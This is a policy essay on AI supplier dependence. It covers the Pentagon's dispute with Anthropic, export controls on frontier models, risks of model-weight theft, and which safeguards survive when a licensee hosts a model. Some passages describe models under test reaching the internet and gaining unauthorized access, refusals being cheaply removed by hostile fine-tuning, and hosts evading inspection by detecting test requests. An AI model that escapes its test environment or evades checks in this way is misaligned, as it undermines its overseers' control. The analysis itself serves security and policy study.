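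The Pentagon feared that a supplier could veto a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to Anthropic's limits. An Anthropic executive later questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that media reports in the court record tied the question to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode made the Pentagon doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. The government also pointed to 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

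Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, also argues that vendors who keep control over lawful military uses leave commanders uncertain about a tool they depend on.

Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough to carry out lethal attacks on its own, and that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to any particular operation, and he told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the one in question. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

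The court record supports Anthropic against the most alarming charge, that it could switch Claude off during a battle. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. It also could not check whether officers kept to the two limits. The government has a better argument about future versions, because Anthropic shapes each one in training, and a military that wants up-to-date AI has to keep accepting new ones. But the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every version before they use it, and the government did not explain in the record why those tests would miss a harmful change.

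### Seven months to replace Claude

OpenAI announced a contract for classified work the day after the ban. The company said it had set its own limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, but Endrias and Rozenshtein note that the published wording may permit any lawful use. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*.

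The Pentagon found a willing supplier in one day but needed about seven months to move its classified work. On June 8, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. On September 11, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) described a fast-tracked migration that was nearly finished.

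The slow move did limited damage because Claude kept running in the meantime. Endrias and Rozenshtein cite a Wall Street Journal report that American strikes in Iran used Anthropic's technology hours after Trump announced the ban. Officials never had to choose between an untested model and none, as a ministry that lost M overnight would. An emergency replacement may therefore take less than seven months.

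Many civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic's models within days. The General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, suspended them all on its shared AI platform on February 27. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude on March 3, so a veterans' hospital that used it had almost no time to test another model. On March 2, the health department told its staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which European banks have to do before they sign a contract for a critical service.

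The ban also affected products that contained Claude. One Anthropic partner switched to a rival's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration, and trade associations told the court that their members might have to rebuild what they sold to the government. A hospital whose patient-record software contains M can likewise lose it without ever having dealt with lab A.

### Why two courts disagreed

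Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government could rely on two laws with different definitions of a supply-chain risk.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A defense purchasing law from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose interference counts | That of an "adversary" | That of "any person" |
| First ruling | March 26: the court blocked the ban and the label | April 8: the court refused to suspend the label |
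| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic on most claims | September 25: for the Pentagon, by 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a hearing beforehand. She cited Hegseth's threat, days before the ban, to treat Anthropic as essential to national defense. She also cited a March 4 message, sent the day after the formal determination against Anthropic, in which Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on a contract. The first order in the case did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from changing suppliers.

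The D.C. Circuit read the facts differently in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. The 2018 law also covers manipulation that denies a product's function, and the majority decided that Anthropic's good intentions made no difference because the definition depends on what a supplier does, not why. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a word like "sabotage" in the law refers to deceptive acts, not limits that a company states openly. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

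On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 that court has reversed rulings that favored the executive.

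Meanwhile, other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. News reports in April said the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported in early September that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the company and Trump as "in tune", while Michael insisted that the label still stood. A supplier can thus be banned at one agency and welcome at another, and a contractor that serves both has to keep two versions of its product.

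### The export controls of June 12

In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The Commerce Department's controls of June 12 restrict what foreigners may receive, but Americans lost access to Mythos and Fable too. This is probably because the controls also apply to foreigners inside the United States, and a company that sells access online to almost anyone seldom knows its customers' nationalities.

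The controls applied to two models, so customers could presumably still buy Anthropic's older models and whatever its rivals already had on sale. Customers who needed the newest model had fewer options. On June 26 OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to hold back the wider launch. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad release, according to the Center for American Progress. A customer replacing Fable with OpenAI's newest model would therefore have waited at least 26 days. A second American lab gives customers an alternative if the first goes bankrupt, but the government can hold back both labs' models.

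Anthropic was selling Fable to the public again by November, when version 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' index. A hospital still cannot predict which model the government will hold back next, because the administration has not published its rules for new models.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the government acted in near-total secrecy and without clear authority from Congress. If a state withdraws a model because it is dangerous, it will also want to withdraw B's copy. A license that guaranteed service through such an order would defeat the order's purpose. The hospital could reasonably ask for a transition period instead, at least for harmless uses such as drafting letters. The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Claude, after officials had called Anthropic a threat to national security.

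### What Memorandum 11 requires

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, replacing a Biden-era memorandum. The new memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (White House, 2026), blames earlier administrations for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors". It applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role.

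Section 4(a) gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to update their purchasing so that they can quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". The stated aim is to close the gap between what the public can use and what officials can use. The section sets no minimum number of vendors, and it does not require agencies to test a backup for each task, reserve computing capacity for one, or check whether two vendors rent computers from the same cloud company. An agency could sign eight contracts and still run all its important work on one model.

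Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the military depends on, disable or degrade it, or "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording does not make clear whether the approval condition applies to all of these acts or only to modification. The White House's summary applies it to disabling and degrading as well.

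The meaning of "preventing use" is also unclear. If the phrase covers only technical control, Anthropic already complied, because it could not reach Claude Gov after delivery. If it also covers a contractual right to forbid a use, the two limits that started the dispute would break the rule. OpenAI's limits would too, if they bind the government. Nguyen and Horowitz, two former officials, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Nguyen thinks the clause settles who controls a deployed system but leaves open whether the lab, the president, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful.

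Section 3(b) requires agencies, where the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against these policies, including contracts on which those companies are only subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year and must report each one to the White House. This penalty works against section 4(a), because each company an agency drops leaves it with fewer suppliers. Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

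The memorandum is a rule for buyers, like the first order on the ladder. It tells agencies what to buy and on what terms, and a lab takes on duties only by signing a contract. To meet section 2(c), a lab may have to place a copy of its weights on machines it cannot reach, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. But the agency does not own that copy, and B gets no right to sell M from it. Section 4(f) comes closest to sharing. It tells agencies to start "joint AI data and model exchanges", but these serve only national security agencies. The memorandum also states that it creates no enforceable rights against the government, so even a soldier whose only model failed could not rely on it in court.

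The rule's main advantage over a compulsory license is speed. The Pentagon did not have to value M, win a lawsuit or supervise a handover before signing with OpenAI. It also avoided the security risk of sending one lab's weights to another. But the rule works only for a customer that labs want to please, and only while several labs have models good enough for the job.

The memorandum doesn't require agencies to publish their new purchasing procedures, and it calls for a classified annex on sensitive matters, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether the agencies met the October deadline in substance. The best public evidence is the migration that Vincent described, which was due to end at about the same time. It shows that the Pentagon could move its classified work to other labs' models, but not that it now keeps a tested substitute for each task. An agency that replaced Claude with one other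 model would be no safer from a cut-off than before.

### Civilian contracts and the defense bill

Civilian agencies have their own AI clauses, but the best-known ones concern a model's content. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman 2026) describes an Energy Department letter that makes compliance with the administration's "Unbiased AI Principles" a condition of winning a contract and getting paid. The clause applies to subcontractors at every level. A lab that never signs a federal contract can still face federal terms, because a company that builds on its model must pass them on.

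A continuity clause could spread in the same way. Tillipman's example is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act, which required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Suppliers found it cheaper to build accessibility into every product than to keep a separate line for federal buyers, and other buyers began to ask for accessible products. If agencies required medical software to work with at least two labs' models, suppliers might well sell the same version to private hospitals. That would give the hospital in Lyon some protection without an order to any lab.

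The General Services Administration's shared platform could also help, because an agency that can use many models through one service can switch between them without a new purchase. In February, however, the platform let the government cut off every user from one company's models at once.

Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's main elements into the coming defense and intelligence bills. He mentions the revised rules on autonomous weapons, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for staff, computing and independent testing. He does not mention a duty to keep a working second supplier. Unless Congress enacts one, the next president could withdraw the preference for several vendors as easily as Trump replaced Biden's memorandum.

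### Which interruptions a license would have prevented

A license for B to run M would not have helped the civilian agencies in February, because Trump's order covered Anthropic's technology and so would have covered a copy of Claude at B. Those agencies needed another developer's model that they had already tested. Most lost access for only weeks before Judge Lin's order of March 26 lifted the ban, but they did not know the ban would be that short when they switched Claude off.

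In June, Fable's users could have kept access only through a supplier outside American control. A French company that had received the weights in May could have gone on serving the hospital in Lyon after June 12, because the American government could not have deleted its copy. But American export rules can also apply to foreign companies, and one that needs American chips or customers might have stopped anyway. The United States would also have had to let the weights leave the country.

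A compulsory license could have helped the Pentagon, which wanted the same model on different terms. Claude was already running on its contractors' systems, but the Pentagon lacked permission for every lawful use and assurance about the next version. A license could have granted that permission and spared the Pentagon much of the move to other models. The licensee would also have needed the right to modify Claude, since changing the contract does not remove refusals that Anthropic trained into the model. Even then, the Pentagon would have had only the early 2026 version of Claude unless the order also covered its successors.

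Such an order would have forced Anthropic to provide Claude for uses it considered unsafe. Its purpose would not have been continuity, because Anthropic was still willing to supply Claude on the old terms. The Pentagon also had an easier way to get what it wanted, since it could sign with OpenAI the next day.

Licenses and escrow are best suited to cases where a lab goes bankrupt or walks away from its customers, and neither happened in these two disputes. Anthropic came closest to walking away when Amodei offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

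## How more copies change the risk of theft and spread

A license or an escrow deposit protects the hospital by putting M's weights in a second place, but this also gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Defense buyers faced a milder form of this problem. A spy who stole the Tomahawk's drawings would still have needed a factory and trained workers, and the missile's two makers took years to be ready even with each other's full help. M's weights are the finished product, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists only two other things a thief would need. One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of output. The other is the model's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect, which the thief might work out from the file.

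A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so someone could steal M without A noticing. Nobody could undo the theft, because anyone who receives the file can copy it again.

Trusted recipients have leaked models before. RAND counts one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from Mistral AI. LLaMA reached the open internet in March 2023, about a week after Meta offered it to approved researchers. Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked its model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a lab may not notice a theft and has little reason to announce one.

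### Five levels of security

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
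| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state agencies |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies |

Much of RAND's advice for levels 2 and 3 is to keep the weights on a small number of monitored systems, reduce the number of staff who can reach them, and have those staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. An order to share M works against this advice because it creates more copies and gives more people access to them.

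In mid-2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the frontier labs at roughly level 3. Anthropic's own risk report of February 2026 suggests that the company falls a little short. The report describes protections meant to stop most attackers who do not work for a state, but it excludes governments that target the company specifically. It also excludes "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. RAND's level 3 covers insiders without that exception.

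Labs are trying to improve their security. Anthropic's safety roadmap aims for a large set of security improvements by July 2027. In May the company doubted that it could move its work onto isolated networks within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolation soon. Level 5 is further off. The first draft of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out only in May, and Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, proposes a national program to reach it. A state could not expect B to reach Level 5 in the months before M goes out of date.

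The state could instead require B to match A's level before B receives the file. RAND's levels suit this because they already cover a separate organization running the model on its own machines. But an inspector would have to visit B, since companies' written promises are hard to measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares 12 company policies, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and lists weight security as a common element. One developer promised in its policy to make theft "extremely difficult for non-state actors, and eventually state-level actors". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that policy zero for measurable security thresholds.

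### What each additional holder adds

If each organization with a copy of M's weights (a "holder") has a 2 percent chance of having them stolen in a given year, and the holders' risks are independent, the chance that five holders all avoid theft is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 percent. The chance of at least one theft is therefore 9.6 percent. All the inputs in the table are invented.

| Holders of M | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
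|---|---|
| A alone, at 2 percent | 2.0 percent |
| A and one careful licensee, each at 2 percent | 4.0 percent |
| A and four careful licensees, each at 2 percent | 9.6 percent |
| A at 2 percent and one weak licensee at 10 percent | 11.8 percent |
| A at 2 percent and an offline copy in escrow at 0.2 percent | 2.2 percent |

One weak licensee adds more risk than four careful ones. If A halved its own risk, the total with the weak licensee, B, would fall only from 11.8 to 10.9 percent. If B halved its risk, the total would fall to 6.9 percent. Anthropic's roadmap similarly describes a single company's security as a matter of "the strength of the weakest link". The calculation probably understates B's risk, because thieves can choose their target. Once they learn that B is easier to rob than A, B's 10 percent will rise.

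Outside partners have been the weak point in some recent incidents. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes how a contractor's access let outsiders reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the day of its limited release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces three other incidents to a mistake in setting up a third party's test environment, where models under test got onto the internet and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Neither case is known to have exposed weights, but both began with a company that Anthropic had chosen and could have dropped. A developer would have less choice over a licensee that the state picked.

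The holders' risks would not be independent, because many hosts use the same serving software. Suppose half of each company's 2 percent risk comes from flaws in shared software that would expose all five at once. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 9.6 to 5.9 percent, because more of the thefts would happen together. That helps A, since a second theft of the same file adds little harm. But the hospital, which wanted B as a backup, could lose both A and B to the same flaw on the same day. The companies would also repair the flaw at different speeds. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time from discovering a weakness to having a working way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to about 10 hours. A licensee that takes a week to install a repair would be exposed for most of that week.

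The risk also builds up over time. If A and the weak licensee both hold M for three years, the chance of at least one theft is 31 percent, compared with 6 percent if only A holds it. Most of the danger lies in the first months, because M would be worth much less to a thief by the third year. Those are also the months when the customers who most need M would want B to run it.

Not every theft would lead to a disaster. In the earlier royalty example, one extra percentage point of risk of a $50 billion disaster canceled most or all of the gain from licensing. The weak licensee raises the chance of theft by 9.8 points, so licensing to it would have the same effect if about one theft in ten led to such a disaster. With a careful licensee, about one theft in two would have to. Nobody has a good estimate of how often theft would lead to such a disaster, and I would put more weight on the comparison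 between licensees than on any of the totals.

### Keeping the second copy sealed

Escrow adds the least risk because nobody uses the copy. An agent can keep it offline and require several people to unlock it together. The risk rises if A fails and the agent has to release the file. If there is a 5 percent chance of this in a given year, and the weak licensee then holds M for the whole year, the total risk is about 2.7 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for a weak licensee that runs M all the time. B could rehearse on one of A's older models, so that M stays sealed until B needs it. A would still have to send the agent a new file whenever it updated M, and each delivery would add a chance of theft.

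A state that wants B to serve customers every day could require sealed hardware. It unlocks the weights only inside protected chips, so B's staff can send M requests but cannot read the file. RAND lists such hardware among its measures for level 4, "when available". *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for stronger sealed hardware and describes today's version as insufficient for some national security settings. Sealed hardware might therefore bring B's risk closer to A's, but it cannot be relied on to stop a determined government.

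If A holds the keys, it can switch off B's copy and leave the hospital with no protection against a refusal to serve, while if B holds them, the seal protects little. A neutral agent could hold them under the same release terms as an escrow deposit, which is more cumbersome but preserves the order's purpose. Sealing suits a license to run M better than a license to modify it, because B's engineers would struggle to change a file they could not examine.

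Sealed copies also make it harder for a supervisor to see which model a company is running. Anthropic's roadmap describes a prototype, tested on its live service, that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. A supervisor could use a similar check to confirm that B's machines run M and that A is not secretly serving its own customers a better version.

A seal would not protect the knowledge passed on under an order to teach B. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that the techniques behind a model are spread over code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give some of them away. It identifies 44 ways they could leak. A company that learned to train M's successor would have to guard both this knowledge and the weights, and its engineers would take the knowledge with them to their next jobs.

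### How much a theft would add

If an open-weight model will match M within months, stealing M gives a thief a head start of only those months. Even for hacking skills, where open-weight models are relatively far behind, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that puts the gap at four to seven months. The theft of M's ability to draft letters or check prescriptions would hurt A's sales but harm hardly anyone else.

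The argument is weaker for the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group so they could secure important software before others had a similar model. A theft in that period would have taken away their head start. The model weights are also more dangerous than the product most people buy. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, and that Fable passes risky requests to a weaker one. A company licensed to sell Fable would therefore hold the weights of Mythos, and anyone who stole them would get the model without that protection.

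The open-weight argument also depends on Chinese labs, which publish most of the strong open models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and thinks the government has not decided how to balance them. If the government stopped the releases, the gap would widen and a stolen M would stay valuable for longer.

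Rivals can also learn from M without stealing it, through distillation, so some of M's ability may leak out through its answers however well A and B guard the weights. Distillation is less attractive than theft because it requires a large number of M's answers and a training run, and the resulting imitation comes out later than M and can lack some of its abilities. A can also resist it. Fable, for example, hands distillation requests to the weaker model. A second source would give distillers another place to buy M's answers, and B would have less reason to turn them away, since it earns money on every answer while A bears most of the loss when a competitor appears. An order should therefore hold B to the same limits on distillation as A, and the two would have to share information about suspicious customers, because a distiller could split its requests between them.

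Commercial hosting has already put copies of some models in other companies' data centers. Amazon and Google host Claude, and Microsoft has OpenAI's weights. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the clouds that run them, and worried that executives at a cloud company could order a theft. Anthropic's deputy security chief replied that the company applies its security standard in cloud environments too. Another employee said that the standard is not meant to stop this kind of theft, and that it was unlikely anyway.

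The two sides disagreed about how many people counted as insiders. Habryka read Anthropic's definition as covering 2,000 to 3,000 people, while outsiders had assumed 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee doubted that thousands of people at its partners had authorized access to the weights. Habryka guessed there was a 6 percent chance that at least one of Google, Amazon and Microsoft would try to take a competitor's weights within a year, whether or not it succeeded.

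A state can limit the added risk of theft by licensing a company that already hosts the model. If Amazon already has M in its data centers, giving it the right to keep serving M after A withdraws adds no new holder, and the hospital gets a legally secure backup at almost no extra risk. But this leaves power with the few companies that already have the chips and the copies. A new host brings more independence, but it also gives thieves a new set of buildings, employees and suppliers to target.

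### Export controls before and after release

Export controls are most useful while the weights are still secret. The US government can forbid A to send them abroad or show them to foreign engineers, so Washington could veto any license to a French B, whichever government ordered it. According to Lawfare, the June controls on Mythos and Fable were the first that the United States had applied to an AI model instead of chips. They required a license to give any foreign person access, including to a model that stayed on Anthropic's machines (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

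The Chinese lab Z.ai released its open GLM-5.2 model the next day. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* argues that the 18-day shutdown helped Chinese developers and damaged trust in American suppliers. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, attributes the reversal of the controls partly to the availability of similar capabilities elsewhere, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that Washington should abandon controls that miss their aims. These are good objections to cutting off a service that customers can replace, but they are much weaker against a rule that keeps an unpublished file in the country, because foreign customers can still use M through A.

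A rule about the weights file does not cover what the model writes. Just Security warns that frontier models can probably produce technical information that export laws restrict, and that those laws assume separate transfers between known parties. Each additional host would have to decide which of its customers could receive that information.

Once a lab publishes weights, it loses control of them. Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says published weights are "shared globally in minutes" and a ban would stop only legitimate American users. The article replies that safety reviews are pointless without some way to restrict models that fail them. Khawam thinks controls can still work after release, but only at the right chokepoints. The most likely ones seem to be chips and commercial hosts, since a model the size of Kimi K3 needs dozens of linked chips. The government could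 limit who buys those chips and forbid American cloud companies to run the model, which would hinder a small criminal group far more than a state with its own data centers. After a theft, the government would have only these measures left, and could use them only if someone had noticed the theft.

The hospital in Lyon has the hardest case because export controls on weights are meant to prevent the kind of copy that would have kept Fable running there in June. The US government might accept a sealed machine in France if an American agency held the keys, but it could then still turn the machine off.

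## What happens to safety measures when a second company runs the model

Even if nobody steals M's weights from licensee B, M may be less safe there than at lab A, because the weights include only the safeguards that A trained into the model. If someone with a hospital login asks M how to make a poison and M doesn't refuse, a filter on A's servers may block the answer and A's staff may close the account, but B may have no such filter or staff.

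According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer check who the users are, restrict the model's inputs and outputs, or oversee where it runs. A compulsory license is easier to manage than publication because the state knows which company holds the weights and can require it to rebuild the missing safeguards.

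| Safeguard | What B gets with the weights | What B still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into M | All of them, until someone trains M further | New safety tests after every change |
| Dangerous material left out of M's training | The full benefit | Control over the documents and search tools it connects to M |
| Filters on requests and answers | Nothing | A's filters or its own |
| Account checks | Nothing | Rules on who may use M, and news of whom A has banned |
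| Monitoring | Nothing | Staff, software and records of past misuse |
| Incident response | Nothing | Warnings from A, and a deadline for installing fixes |

Safeguards that don't transfer with the model can matter a great deal. A licensee that sold Anthropic's Fable without the step that passes risky requests to a weaker model would in effect be selling Mythos. NIST, the US standards agency, published an evaluation comparing the hacking skills of the open-weight model Kimi K3 with those of American closed models. TechInformed reports that the testers switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The strongest American models tested fully exploited flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 20 of 41 tasks on average. The evaluation doesn't show how many of those attempts the safeguards would have stopped.

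### How long trained safeguards last

If B trained M further on hospital work, such as writing discharge letters, B could accidentally make M answer dangerous questions it used to refuse. Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which ordinary, widely used training data weakened models' refusals. They recommend new tests whenever a developer changes a model's training, its tools or the way it is released, and an order could require the same of B.

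Safety measures are also easy to remove deliberately. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for making a trained model forget dangerous knowledge withstand only several hundred steps of hostile further training, where each step is a small adjustment to the weights. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). The cost would be higher for a model as large as M, but it would not stop B, which will have plenty of chips. The state would have to rely on inspections and penalties to keep B from removing M's refusals.

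A developer can get more durable protection by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several small models from scratch, some on data stripped of text related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter dropped every document that contained two or more blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the main training set. The filtered models did as well as the others on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training, more than ten times as many as models protected after training.

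The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool. None of the defenses withstood an attack that combined such information with further training. The models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, and the tests used exam questions as a proxy for dangerous ability.

Filtering M's training data after an order arrives would not help, because M has already learned the material. A would have to train a new model, and the hospital would have to test that model from the beginning. A government that expects to license future models could require filtering before A trains them. But some legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, might then get a less useful model from both A and B.

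Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Its predecessor had scored 33 percent, so the removal canceled only about a sixth of the increase between the two models. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, says that the new model has the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its later training, so the base had probably already learned much of what Moonshot wanted to leave out.

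The 81 percent figure is also for the model as Moonshot released it, and someone could train the missing skill back in. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing for this by training the model for harmful uses before release. A state should want that test for M before it chooses any licensee.

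### Whether two hosts deliver the same model

The hospital can skip most of its testing when it moves from A to B only if M behaves the same way at both. Open-weight models offer good evidence on this because many companies run the same file.

In November 2025, Moonshot AI sent a set of 4,000 requests to its Kimi K2 model at a dozen outside hosts to test tool calls, the messages a model writes to make another program do something, such as fetch a patient's record. The other program can read a tool call only if the format is exactly right. *K2 Vendor Verifier* shows that five hosts got the format right every time, while four got it right only 72 or 73 percent of the time. One of the five still differed too much from Moonshot's own service in when it called a tool.

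Some of these failures came from steps that Moonshot's servers perform and the weights do not include. For example, its servers rename the labels on earlier tool calls before the model reads them, and hosts that skipped this step could confuse the model. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a free program for serving models, and at first got very different results from Moonshot's. The fix included correcting the template that arranges a conversation before the model reads it. If A left such a step out of its instructions, B might not notice until customers complained, and it would be hard to prove that A had done it on purpose.

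Moonshot sells access to its own models, so it gains when customers doubt other hosts, but researchers at the Chinese company Tencent also found differences. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent 12 short prompts 50 times each to six outside hosts of a DeepSeek model and compared the answers with those from DeepSeek's own service. All six hosts differed measurably, but the size of the difference had little relation to how well a host answered difficult science questions.

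Longer tasks may suffer more when a second company runs the model. One host completed 82.6 percent of the computer tasks that required the least output from the model, but only 13.6 percent of those that required the most. Longer tasks are harder anyway, and Wu and colleagues treat the link between this drop and the host's erratic answers as exploratory. If the link is real, B could pass the hospital's test on short letters and still fail to summarize a patient's twenty-year history.

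The service around the model also varies. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines hosts of open-weight models in late 2025. Most prices were close to the developer's, but speed and the length of text a host would accept varied widely. Some hosts reported success when a request had failed, which could lead a hospital's software to file an empty letter. Hosts may also add their own safety layers, so one could refuse a question that another answers. Li and colleagues work for a company that routes requests between hosts and benefits when customers think the differences matter.

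An inspector could check B's copy cheaply. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a set of tests that takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. At $2 an hour per chip, each run would cost $480, and daily runs would cost about $175,000 a year. Moonshot also lets hosts test new models before release, and an order could require A to do the same for B.

But Wu and colleagues warn that a host could recognize test requests and send only those to a faithful copy. The inspector would do better to use requests that look like the hospital's daily work, and change them often. These tests also mostly measure accuracy, so the inspector would need a separate set of harmful requests to find out whether B's filters work as well as A's.

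### Who answers for a modified model in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts most duties for a general-purpose model on its "provider", normally the company that developed it and put it on the market. For the most capable models, these duties include testing, reporting serious incidents and protecting the weights. If B ran M unchanged, A would probably remain the provider, even though it could not see what happened on B's servers. An order would therefore have to make B report incidents to A or to the regulator.

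According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the rule, company B could become a provider if its changes to model M significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under a rough test in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a modification qualifies if it used more than a third as much computing as the original training.

Someone can weaken M's refusals with far less training than the Commission's one-third threshold. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of text, and attacked them by training them on at most 300 million more. That is about 0.05 percent of the original training, roughly 600 times below the threshold. A regulator could still hold B responsible under the general wording, since the threshold is only a guide, but B and the hospital could not be sure in advance whether it would.

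Where the Act does make a modifier the provider, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. That limit would be hard to apply to a dangerous answer that A's data made possible and B's fine-tuning allowed. Tse and colleagues consider it unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model for harmful purposes. The state could settle much of this for M by making B responsible in the license for any version it has trained further, however little. B would then have good reason to ask A for complete safety tests, and A would have good reason to keep records of exactly what it delivered.

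### What the White House Accord covers

The United States relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on September 29. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

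Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and have set January dates for board reviews and minimum standards for internal controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The standards are due by January 31, 2027, so it isn't yet clear whether they will cover customer-facing safeguards such as filters and account checks.

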